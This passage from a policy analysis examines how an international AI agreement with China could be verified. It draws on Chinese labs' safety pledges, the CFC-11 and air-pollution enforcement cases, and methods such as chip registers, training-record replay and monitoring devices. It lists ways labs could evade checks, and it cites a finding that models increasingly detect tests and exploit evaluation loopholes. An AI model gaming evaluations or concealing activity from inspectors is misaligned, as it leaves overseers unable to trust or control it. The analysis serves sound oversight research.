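Moonshot's method is harder to undo because the company removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, leaving the model less to learn from. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Because the weights are public, outsiders can check the 81% but not the 90.5%, so they cannot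 verify how much Moonshot reduced the score.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Pledge of December 2024 | Conduct on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed May 2024 | Signed | No framework by autumn 2025; delayed GLM-5.3's weights in 2026 and published hacking scores |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | Signed February 2025 | Signed | No framework by autumn 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Signed | Reportedly described in July 2025 how it had applied the pledge |
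| Moonshot | Did not sign | Not among first signers | Removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Did not sign | Not among first signers | Published a risk framework and test results in 2025 |

Knowing which labs had signed would not have helped predict this conduct. With so few cases, a single new document from MiniMax or DeepSeek could change that conclusion. The table also includes only public conduct, so a lab that quietly dropped a dangerous model would not appear in it.

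Moonshot and Zhipu may have had other reasons for restraint. Both acted while Washington and Beijing were discussing limits on open models, and showing some caution was an easy way to argue that open releases could continue. The restraint is still real, but a lab with that motive could drop the practice once the political debate turns to other issues.

### Western signers

Western companies have also left promises unkept. The most detailed study covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023, before the Seoul commitments. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pledge's own wording to divide the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. Companies received one point for each indicator if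 their public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that they had done what they promised, and zero otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had had only five months. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The promise hardly applied to some of those eleven, because they do not mainly develop models.

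Secrecy could lower a company's score, as it could in the SemiAnalysis count. A company may have had good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, and only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting. The two numbers are not otherwise comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured how many of its promises a company could document, while SemiAnalysis measured how many releases came with a test result.

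The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading labs, had the six highest scores, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. This would be expected if the companies that already intended to do these things signed first. The study scored only companies that had signed, so it cannot show whether signing changed their conduct. It recommends that companies report after six months on what they have done, especially anything they would not have done without the pledge.

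The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published newer grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic earned the best grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France all failed, and Mistral came last. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

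The failing grades only partly support that conclusion, since the two labs that led the assessment areas are both American. They do show that signing the Seoul commitments predicts little about a lab's grade. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but so did xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek, the only one of the three failing companies that had not signed, did no worse than Mistral.

A Chinese lab that published nothing would not be unusual among signers of the Seoul commitments, but it would be well behind the leading American labs. Some of those labs had already published safety frameworks when the commitments were made, while Zhipu would have had to write one.

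### Framework 3.0 and the state's view of severe risk

Chinese officials have paid more attention to catastrophic risk over the past two years, mostly in nonbinding documents. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that also writes the standard for registering chatbots, issued version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's newsletter covered the framework on 23 September. Two weeks earlier, it reported that China's AI regulator was warning about the risks of losing control of AI and of combining AI with biology.

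The framework sets out which risks companies and officials should consider and how they might respond, but a company that ignores it commits no offence. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the previous version, released by two bodies under the CAC, was also not binding but could indicate which technical standards, and possibly regulations, were coming.

A framework could quickly become an obligation without a new law. If TC260 amended its chatbot standard to test whether models help with biological weapons, labs would in practice have to run that test before launching a public service.

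Other official bodies give severe risks less priority. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in its earlier report, though it wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation. In July 2026 the authorities began building another safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

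Xi spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference that month. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known mention of the risk specifically about AI, after a broader warning about future technologies in January. The *Forum*'s contributors were not sure that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the phrase, but the CAC's warning and the new framework followed within two months.

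Labs have also put their names to recommendations that are stronger than their own pledges. In November 2026, a programme of the World Internet Conference, which promotes Chinese views on internet governance, published a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. For risks with widespread effects that would be hard to reverse, the report recommends dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, thresholds that developers set in advance, and a way to shut a system down. It also recommends that governments and companies coordinate so that others can check safety commitments and track them over time.

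The report's contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Ant and MiniMax. It does not represent their employers' positions, so their participation is not a promise by the companies. But MiniMax had committed to publish thresholds of this kind by February 2025, and AI Frontiers found that autumn that it had not.

### Enforcement on catastrophic risk

No known summons, campaign or penalty has yet concerned catastrophic risk from a Chinese lab's model. The CAC's campaigns dealt with other harms, such as fraud and deepfakes, and its September inquiry was about leaked data. October's draft export catalogue comes closest, since it would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, but it would not restrict that technology's use inside China.

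Officials may have acted privately, for example by asking Zhipu to wait two weeks or Moonshot to filter its data. To outsiders, complying with such a request would look like a voluntary decision, and the labs would have reason to present it as one. No press report describes such a request. The simplest explanation is that officials enforce the rules they have, and those rules do not cover dangerous capabilities.

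Police inspections in 2026 fit this explanation. The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local officers inspect registered AI models and services across the country. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that more than 60% of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and that over 200 services did not meet the national cybersecurity requirements. Binding rules cover both training data and cybersecurity.

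The signers of the December 2024 pledge had promised to protect their training data and secure their systems, so the inspections may have tested those promises. But the bureau did not name the companies it inspected or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell whether any signers failed.

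## Pollution controls and the ozone treaty: promises checked by independent measurement

Outsiders cannot check most of what Chinese labs have promised on frontier safety, because the tests happen inside the companies. China's promise to stop making ozone-depleting gases was easier to check because scientists in other countries could measure those gases in the air. In 2018 they announced that someone was still producing one of them. Data on air pollution inside China also help answer two questions the technology cases left open: whether local officials report honest figures, and whether companies keep complying after a campaign ends.

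### The return of CFC-11

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991. One of the banned gases is CFC-11, which manufacturers used in refrigeration and to make insulating foam. Countries must report any production to a UN secretariat, and according to their own reports, all of them had stopped producing CFC-11 by the start of 2010.

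Emissions were bound to continue long after that, because old foam and cooling equipment slowly leak the gas. Scientists estimate the yearly total from air samples, which two monitoring networks collect at 13 remote sites. If *M* is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, Δ*M* its change over a year and τ the average time the gas survives, yearly emissions are

*E* = Δ*M* + *M*/τ.

CFC-11 survives for roughly fifty years, so the atmosphere destroys about 2% of it each year. If the amount falls by only 1% in a year, new emissions must have replaced about half of the loss.

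With production over, the concentration should have fallen faster each year, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. The table gives the estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year, from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), issued by NOAA, the US government's atmospheric agency.

| Period | Global emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
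| 2014–2017 (global figure: to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The changes in emissions are more certain than the totals. NOAA puts the global rise at 13 ± 7 thousand tonnes a year, although each total could be off by 10 thousand tonnes. A mistake about how long the gas survives, for example, would shift the totals for both periods by nearly the same amount, so it would have little effect on the difference between them.

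The regional figures come from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind brings polluted air to a station, the CFC-11 reading rises above its normal level. Matthew Rigby and colleagues, who published the finding in May 2019, explained in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate the path of each plume, then worked out which emissions, from which places, would best explain the readings. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces.

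That was roughly half of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect the emissions. The two stations also pick up little from western China, so factories there could have gone unnoticed.

### From the air to the factories

Air samples could trace the emissions to a province but not to a company. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-profit based in London, named companies. Its investigators posed as buyers, and Firstpost's *Factories in China still using illegal ozone-depleting CFCs* reports that producers and traders told them most Chinese foam makers still used CFC-11 because it was better and cheaper. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from eighteen companies in ten provinces and estimated that use on the scale these companies described could explain most of the extra emissions.

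Sellers have some reason to tell customers that everyone breaks the rule. But laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that EIA had investigated, and the air measurements did not depend on what the sellers said.

The Chinese government responded to the report in a letter from its embassy, which EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* summarises. The letter said that officials had checked 19 foam companies. They had cleared twelve, found CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six. They had also discovered two illegal producers, and police were looking for the suspects. The plastics industry's trade association called on its members to act against the gas.

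On 3 August 2018 the environment ministry announced a nationwide inspection campaign of the usual kind. Reuters (2018) reported that the ministry would send its own inspectors and ask local authorities to organise self-checks. A month later, according to *Potential ozone-depleting substances found during company inspections* (Hou, 2018), officials had visited more than 1,100 companies and taken suspect materials from several.

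In May 2019, days after the Rigby study appeared, a centre under the ministry rejected its implications. The centre said that the campaign had found no large-scale use of CFC-11, and that sales of legal foaming agents matched the industry's output so closely that significant use was "impossible" (Hou (2019), in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*).

The centre's own enforcement figures make that hard to believe for the earlier years. China Daily reported that between 2010 and the middle of 2018 officials uncovered 14 cases involving CFC-11 and seized 84 tonnes. The extra emissions from eastern China in 2014–2017 alone were about 28,000 tonnes, more than three hundred times as much. Production was higher still, since most of the gas used in foam stays there for years. According to Cooling Post, a trade news site, the ministry counted only four companies punished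 for using CFC-11 in those years.

### What made emissions fall

By 2019, emissions from eastern China were 10 ± 3 thousand tonnes below their 2014–2017 average and had returned to their pre-2013 level. The global concentration was falling by 1.0 ± 0.1% a year, the fastest rate since measurements began in the late 1970s. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the drop in global emissions. Nobody has identified where the remaining 10–70% occurred.

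Some of the decline in CFC-11 production probably came before the August 2018 campaign, and perhaps before anyone had published an accusation. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 along with it. Emissions of both of these related gases from eastern China started to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already shrinking during 2017 and 2018. NOAA's account is roughly that foreign scientists and campaigners exposed the violation and Beijing then stopped it. That fits the sharp global fall in emissions between 2018 and 2019, but it probably explains only part of the decline. Central environmental inspectors toured every province in 2016 and 2017 and may have driven some hidden plants out of business, though that is a guess.

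This timing is also a partial defence for the ministry's centre. Inspectors who arrived in late 2018 may have found little CFC-11 because most producers had recently stopped.

The repair was incomplete. Global CFC-11 emissions in 2019 were still between 2,000 and 24,000 tonnes above what scientists would have expected without the illegal production. Foam in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013 (plausible range 46,000 to 112,000), and it will leak for decades. Carbon tetrachloride emissions also continued. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, a 2024 study, used about 12,000 air samples from two sites and put emissions at 7.6 ± 1.7 thousand tonnes a year. The treaty still allows factories to use the chemical as a raw material, so this number alone does not prove a violation.

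### Local figures before and after automation

In the ozone case, Beijing may have known little more than foreign observers did, since the producers were hiding from it too. For ordinary air pollution, it relied on city governments, whose officials had reason to make their cities' air look clean. China began replacing manually reported readings with automatic monitors that were harder for city officials to influence.

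Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to new monitors to test whether earlier pollution figures had been manipulated. They compared reported pollution just before and just after the exact date each of 654 stations in 123 cities changed over. Actual air quality should not jump on the day a city installs a new monitor, so a jump in the reported figure suggests that the reporting changed.

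Reported PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) also reports that the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities, and both positive and statistically significant in 33. Underreporting seems to have been widespread, not limited to a few notorious cities.

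If the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones, readings should have risen in much the same way everywhere, but more than a quarter of the cities showed no increase. Residents took the new numbers seriously, as online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the change.

### Scrubbers switched on for the inspectors

Accurate readings alone did not keep the air clean. Between December 2015 and late 2017, the central government sent inspection teams to every mainland province in five rounds. Each team stayed for about a month, visited firms unannounced and took complaints from the public. The inspectors punished more than 29,000 companies, imposed 1.4 billion yuan in fines and held almost 18,000 officials to account.

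In the working paper *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu (2020) measured the effect of these inspections on sulphur dioxide, a pollutant from burning coal. They used readings from 2014 to 2018 from the public air monitor nearest to each of 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. They compared the change in cities under inspection with the change over the same weeks in cities not yet inspected. Every province was eventually inspected, and the order did not depend on how polluted each province was. Karplus and Wu also reweighted the comparison plants to resemble the inspected ones in location, age, ownership and earlier pollution.

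Sulphur dioxide near the plants fell by about 22 to 24% (25 to 27 log points) while the inspectors were in town, then climbed back after they left. The gap closed about eight weeks after the inspections in the raw city averages, but the full return took between 24 and 36 weeks in the statistical estimates.

The speed of the change helps explain why it did not last. About 80% of the plants already had scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, but by one estimate running one costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Output fell by only 3 to 7% during the visits, too little to account for the cleaner air, so the plants must have switched on scrubbers they had been leaving idle. Afterwards they produced more electricity than before, perhaps to make up for the lost output.

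Plants that answered to the central or provincial government reverted sooner than those that answered to the city. City regulators have trouble disciplining a company that outranks them. Regulators in Guizhou and Zhengzhou had similar trouble with Ctrip.

The environment ministry had access to the monitors' data throughout, so it could see all this happening. Karplus and Wu offer several reasons why it did not step in. Repeatedly bypassing local governments is politically difficult, and the inspections may have served partly to gather information or to show the public that Beijing was trying.

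Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), however, found in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* that the first round's reductions in PM10 and sulphur dioxide persisted. They studied whole cities, where inspectors may have permanently closed small workshops while power plant managers went back to their earlier practices. The evidence for a lasting effect is weakest where compliance meant running equipment that managers could switch off again.

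### Air samples and training runs

An AI agreement could not rely on a monitoring station like the one at Gosan. CFC-11 drifts across borders, so South Korea could sample it without anyone's permission, and it lasts so long that a violation in 2014 was still measurable years later. A training run takes place inside a building and leaves mostly indirect signs, such as electricity use.

Published models are the closest equivalent to air samples, because anyone can download and test them. But labs choose which models to publish, whereas factories could not control whether their gas reached Korea. The records Anthropic kept of requests from Chinese labs resemble the Korean readings in that the evidence crossed the border without anyone disclosing it. They are weaker proof, however, because they come from one company with an interest in the result, while two separate networks measured the decline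 in CFC-11 and agreed.

A breach was also easier to define for CFC-11. Unreported production after 2010 violated the treaty, so scientists only had to show that it existed. An AI agreement would probably set a limit on computing power or dangerous capabilities, and a lab could dispute how close it had come to that limit.

In other respects AI should be easier to police. The foam campaign had to cover more than a thousand companies, some of them working in secret with cheap equipment. Few companies can train a frontier model, and they need thousands of processors to do it, so inspectors would at least know which companies to check.

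The two domestic studies bear more directly on the labs' promises. Signers of the December 2024 pledge promised to set up a safety team with a named leader. As with an installed scrubber, an official can confirm that such a team exists without learning whether it does any work. A lab that knows an inspection is coming might have every safety procedure running that day. If a lab's reports reach Beijing or a foreign partner through a local office that wants the lab to succeed, they may be too favorable, as Chinese pollution figures from before automated monitoring suggest.

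Detection can also be slow. Emissions of CFC-11 began to rise after 2012, but the scientists did not announce this until 2018. NOAA expects the damage to the ozone layer to be limited despite that delay. A similar delay would be a bigger problem with frontier models, which change far more in a single year than the ozone layer did over that period.

### When Beijing wants the result itself

Detection helped in the ozone case partly because the Chinese government had little to lose by closing illegal foam suppliers. Climate change was harder to address because cutting emissions threatened growth. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that China began to act seriously once its leaders saw the problem as their own.

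China's leaders resisted binding climate targets for years. Through the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%, and blackouts were common. Some Chinese commentators described climate policy as a Western plot to hold the country back. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how warming affected China. Their 2006 report found that it already threatened food security and fragile ecosystems. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan, and public claims that warming was a hoax largely stopped.

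Chan's main evidence that the shift was more than a search for secure energy is that China is trying to use less coal even though it has plenty. But coal smoke also poisons Chinese cities, and weeks of hazardous air in Beijing in 2013 led Xi to declare a "war" on pollution without a treaty. So it is hard to say how much of the shift came from concern about the climate and how much from dirty air or the chance to sell solar panels. Either way, Beijing acted for domestic reasons, which is what matters for AI.

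The change was also slow, with about nine years between the start of the study and the 2011 plan. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao was still telling other governments that rich countries should cut emissions first and that poorer ones should put development first.

Chan thinks AI safety could follow the same path if Chinese policymakers come to see it as a national priority, and that pressing it on them as a foreign demand would work less well. They would not have to believe that superintelligence is near, since cyberattacks and engineered diseases would hurt China too. Chan writes that, until recently, officials concentrated on political and social risks such as deepfakes. The essay appeared at the end of August 2026, shortly before the CAC's warning about loss of control and version 3.0 of the safety framework. Beijing's attention may therefore be shifting faster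 than it did on climate.

Even if a rule served China's national interest, individual companies might not follow it. Beijing had accepted the ban on CFC-11 and had nothing obvious to gain from breaking it, but foam makers in ten provinces still used the gas because it was cheaper.

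## Verifying an international AI agreement in China

AI labs could break an agreement that Beijing had accepted, as the foam makers did, and officials could privately tell a lab that a published rule did not apply to it. So far there is little to verify, because the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks go back to the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026, where US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss AI. Nicholas Burns, a former US ambassador to China, linked this to fears that terrorists or criminals could misuse Anthropic's Mythos model. In CFR's *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*, he compared the talks to those between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis.

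The first dialogue took place in September, around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). When the visit ended, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI", because Trump dislikes the usual term, and it promised the next exchange "by" November where the Chinese text has "in".

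Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs and called the Chinese statement light on details. Such a channel could help after an accident, such as one country's AI agents attacking the other's networks by mistake, but it gives neither government a way to verify what the other is doing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more specific account from Bessent, who said neither side would launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to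 verify, because an observer who saw an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had weighed the decision or only pressed a button.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has taken up proposals from American lawmakers and company heads to slow AI development. Trump rejected them, and *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes" and would rather not cooperate, because it is "leading by a lot". Two days earlier, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

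Xi has publicly called for AI safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he did so at the White House, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports a similar appeal in Shenzhen. But calling for safeguards does not commit China to slower development, and Beijing has been sceptical of American warnings. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a government that expects to be able to control the technology by shutting down a rogue system, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

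There are signs that concern about AI risk is growing in China. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), relays Matt Sheehan's judgement that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about this risk. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, also sees China and the United States converging on the importance of AI safety, and points to public remarks by the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu.

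The American debate often gets stuck on an argument set out in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026): America must slow down before it loses control of AI, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Sheehan told Thompson that the dilemma is real, but doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage. Verification bears on the second step, because it could let each government see that the other had slowed down instead of taking it on trust.

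The more a cheater would gain, the better the checks have to be. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of Thompson's interviewees, says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can build on American safety work. If so, an American slowdown would leave them less to follow, and a small violation in China might matter less than the dilemma suggests.

### Compute, evaluations and withheld models

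A stronger agreement could limit the computing power ("compute") that a lab uses to train a model, require the lab to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities, or forbid it from using models that exceed a set danger level. A lab could cheat on each rule in a different way.

| Rule | What inspectors would need to see | How a lab could break it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | How many chips the lab has and what they ran | Use undeclared chips, or rent some abroad |
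| Compulsory evaluations | Tests of the same model that the lab goes on to use | Test a milder version |
| Withholding dangerous models | Who uses the model inside the company | Keep it private and use it for research |

The compute limit is the easiest to turn into arithmetic. Suppose a lab declares 20,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for ByteDance's chips, in 30 days they can do

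20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations.

If the lab's records cover 1.5 × 10²⁵ of the calculations its chips could have done in a month, about 0.6 × 10²⁵ are unexplained. The chips may have stood idle, or the lab may have used them for an unreported training run. At that rate, a hidden run would take about a year and a half to reach 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in China's draft export catalogue. Inspectors therefore don't have to account for every hour of every chip, but they must keep the unexplained part small and add it up from month to month.

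Evaluations are harder, even with an honest lab. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A lab could therefore run every test the agreement requires and still miss a dangerous ability. Inspectors would have to bring tests the developer had never seen and confirm that the model they tested was the one the lab deployed. Confirming this is simple for open weights because anyone can compare the files.

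Under the third rule, outsiders can see a forbidden release but not a forbidden use inside a lab. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A lab can use a model to help train its successor without having any customers for it, and so without the model ever appearing on the CAC's register.

### Chip records and on-site inspection

Three studies from 2025 examine the methods in detail. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and three depend on people. The layers are largely independent, so a cheater would have to get past all of them, but engineers have yet to build and stress-test much of the technology.

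Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that access can make up for missing technology, since a country that cannot yet trust a sensor can send people to check in person. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues assume that an intelligence agency may have tampered with any device, and they count only the methods that would still work. Even so, they conclude that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology.

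Verification would start with a register of chips. Each government would declare where its AI chips are, and the other would compare the list with what manufacturers made and sold. Inspectors would then count the chips at a random selection of data centres. Informal control could improve China's own register. Because officials approve H200 imports case by case, they know which company asked for how many chips and why, although no published rule requires them to collect this information.

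A foreign government would see only the list Beijing chose to share. Nvidia's sales records offer an independent check, but they will cover less of the labs' computing power as labs move to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200 were few because China is building its own chips, and new American limits on renting chips abroad push labs towards domestic ones. American export controls also give labs a reason to lie. A company that had trained a model on smuggled processors, as the White House alleges Moonshot did, would incriminate itself by declaring them, unless the agreement included an amnesty.

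Counting chips does not show what they computed. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in 2023, and researchers have refined the idea since:

1. During training, the lab regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, with a record of the data and code it used since the last copy.
2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if the lab changed the copy later.
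3. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the training at random and run them again on a computer that both sides trust.
4. If the records are honest, each repeat ends very close to the next saved copy.

Repeating one in every hundred segments of a training run to check the lab's records takes about 1% of the original compute. The check could take place in the lab's own building, so its data would never leave. A private instruction from an official cannot make a false record pass this test, but it can keep a second cluster of chips off the register, so that nobody asks for that cluster's records.

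Inspectors would also need access to the labs. Pinduoduo reportedly obstructed even Chinese officials, and an AI lab might treat foreign inspectors no better unless Beijing pressed it to cooperate. Beijing could do that privately, but a private instruction would not protect the lab's staff from legal liability. Didi submitted its documents to Chinese authorities before giving any to a US court. An engineer who shows training records to a foreign inspector would want a published legal exemption, because officials can deny having given a spoken one.

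Another weakness is that labs could be warned in advance. A lab with a week's notice could switch off an undeclared job as easily as the coal plants switched on their scrubbers, and a friendly local office could give that notice by phone.

### Monitoring devices

Permanent monitoring devices would remove the problem of advance warning. Thousands of chips training one model must exchange data constantly, while chips serving separate customers mostly work alone or in small groups. A device on the network cables can therefore show whether a large group of chips is working on one job, even if it cannot read the data. Another kind of device measures electricity use, which tends to differ between training and serving customers. Chips could also keep signed logs of their own work.

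Neither China nor the United States would trust devices that the other had built. Beijing already worries about the security of American hardware, so it is unlikely to accept a log produced by an Nvidia chip, and Washington would be equally wary of a sensor made in Shenzhen. A partial answer is to build identical devices to an open design and let each side pick some at random to take apart. Harack and colleagues' cautious approach favours ordinary equipment such as cameras, because simple devices offer fewer ways to hide changes.

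Monitoring devices are the verification method least exposed to informal control once installed, because a summons or a phone call can't change the data a cable has already carried. Officials would apply pressure earlier, over which buildings get the devices, or later, by taking weeks to approve repairs. The agreement should treat a long gap in the readings as a violation in itself.

Chinese officials might also want the readings from monitoring devices for themselves. A device that lets foreigners see how heavily a lab uses its chips would let the CAC see this too, and labs that bargain hard with regulators over paperwork would probably resist it.

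### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

Governments would keep spying whatever agreement they signed, using sources that don't require the lab's consent. Satellites can spot new data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. Purchase records, intercepted messages and a rival company's logs, such as Anthropic's logs of Chinese requests, can add detail.

Unwritten orders are harder to find this way because there is no document to steal, but someone has to tell the managers, and managers sometimes talk. The press learned of both the 2026 talks on foreign access and the CAC's September summonses within about a month, but it learned of the warning to Didi only after the punishment had begun. These leaks show that some private instructions get out, but not what share, because nobody can count the ones that stayed secret.

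Intelligence also makes poor public evidence, because a government that accuses the other side may be unable to say how it knows and usually has a stake in the answer. For these reasons, the White House's claims about Moonshot persuaded few researchers.

Hiding a big training run takes many people, any of whom could reveal it. Inspectors can choose engineers at random, interview each alone, and compare the answers with one another and with the records. They might ask which large jobs ran in March, who approved them, and whether anyone told the team to leave something out. A whistleblower programme lets employees come forward on their own initiative and offers them protection or money.

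Informal control does the most damage to interviews with lab engineers. After the reports of surrendered passports at DeepSeek and of talk about making leaks a national security offence, an engineer does not need an explicit threat to understand that an honest answer might get them punished, and inspectors could not tell a frightened engineer from one with nothing to report. Routinely interviewing every senior engineer would help, because nobody would stand out. Holding the interviews abroad and letting families travel too would also help, though Beijing would find this hard to accept.

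### The argument from secret exemptions

Some sceptics would say that no agreement with China can rest on its published rules, and the cases in earlier sections supply the premises:

1. Chinese officials can change what a company does without publishing an order.
2. Companies usually go along with such instructions when the agency has real power over them.
3. Outsiders seldom learn of the instructions.
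4. So a published rule that carries out the agreement would look the same whether Beijing enforced it or had quietly exempted a favoured lab.
5. Foreign governments should therefore gain little confidence from the rule.

The first premise is solid. Officials blocked H200 imports without any published rule, for example. The second has clear exceptions, since Didi listed in New York against reported advice and Ctrip ignored two local regulators. But complying in those cases would have cost the companies money. An exemption would let a lab do what it already wanted to do, so officials would need no leverage over it. So the sceptics' case does not depend on Chinese companies being especially obedient.

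Leaks weaken the third premise without refuting it. The fourth is too strong. A published rule on dangerous-capability evaluations would probably have some effect even if one lab were privately exempted. Local officials enforce published rules against everyone who has no exemption, competitors complain if one lab escapes them, and the state loses face if the exemption becomes public.

In most areas of regulation, 95% compliance would be a success, but one exempt lab in twenty could defeat an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a particular kind of AI system. For that kind of agreement, the text of a rule is weak evidence of how the most capable labs behave, and foreign verifiers should look at chips and records instead.

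### The argument from the power to enforce

The opposite argument starts from the same power over companies and finds it reassuring:

1. The Chinese state can halt a product in days, as it did with Ant's share sale and Didi's app.
2. Frontier labs depend on the state for chips, registration and permission to export.
3. Few companies can train a frontier model, so officials know whom to watch.
4. If China's leaders want an agreement to work, they will use this power.
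5. So Beijing can enforce an agreement it wants, perhaps faster than a government that first needs a new law.

The first premise is about visible products. An app store can delete an app, but officials can't stop a training run they don't know about or recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Straits Times describes confidence that officials could simply shut AI systems down, which assumes they know what to shut down. The ghost cake shops, for example, kept trading until a customer complained about some flowers. The third premise helps because there are far fewer labs than cake shops, but Chinese inspectors can't reach chips rented abroad.

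The argument depends most on the fourth premise. China's leaders could easily want an agreement in the month of a summit, but it would have to last through years in which they cared less about it. The coal plants' emissions climbed back after the inspectors left, and Angela Zhang's dynamic pyramid model predicts such swings. The leaders would have a strong reason to relax enforcement if a Chinese lab had a chance to overtake its American rivals.

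SAMR's record gives this argument more support. Where officials wrote down exactly what a company had to change and kept checking, as with Huolala's commissions, the changes appear to have held. That suggests an agreement should be turned into specific orders to named labs and checked for years, rather than left to a general instruction to behave.

The two arguments are compatible, because one concerns what foreigners can know and the other what Beijing can do. Beijing's power to enforce an agreement gives negotiators good reason to think one is worth having, but it is no evidence that China is complying, since a state that can enforce rules in private can also grant exemptions in private.

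### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how much a promise and a series of inspections could each be worth.

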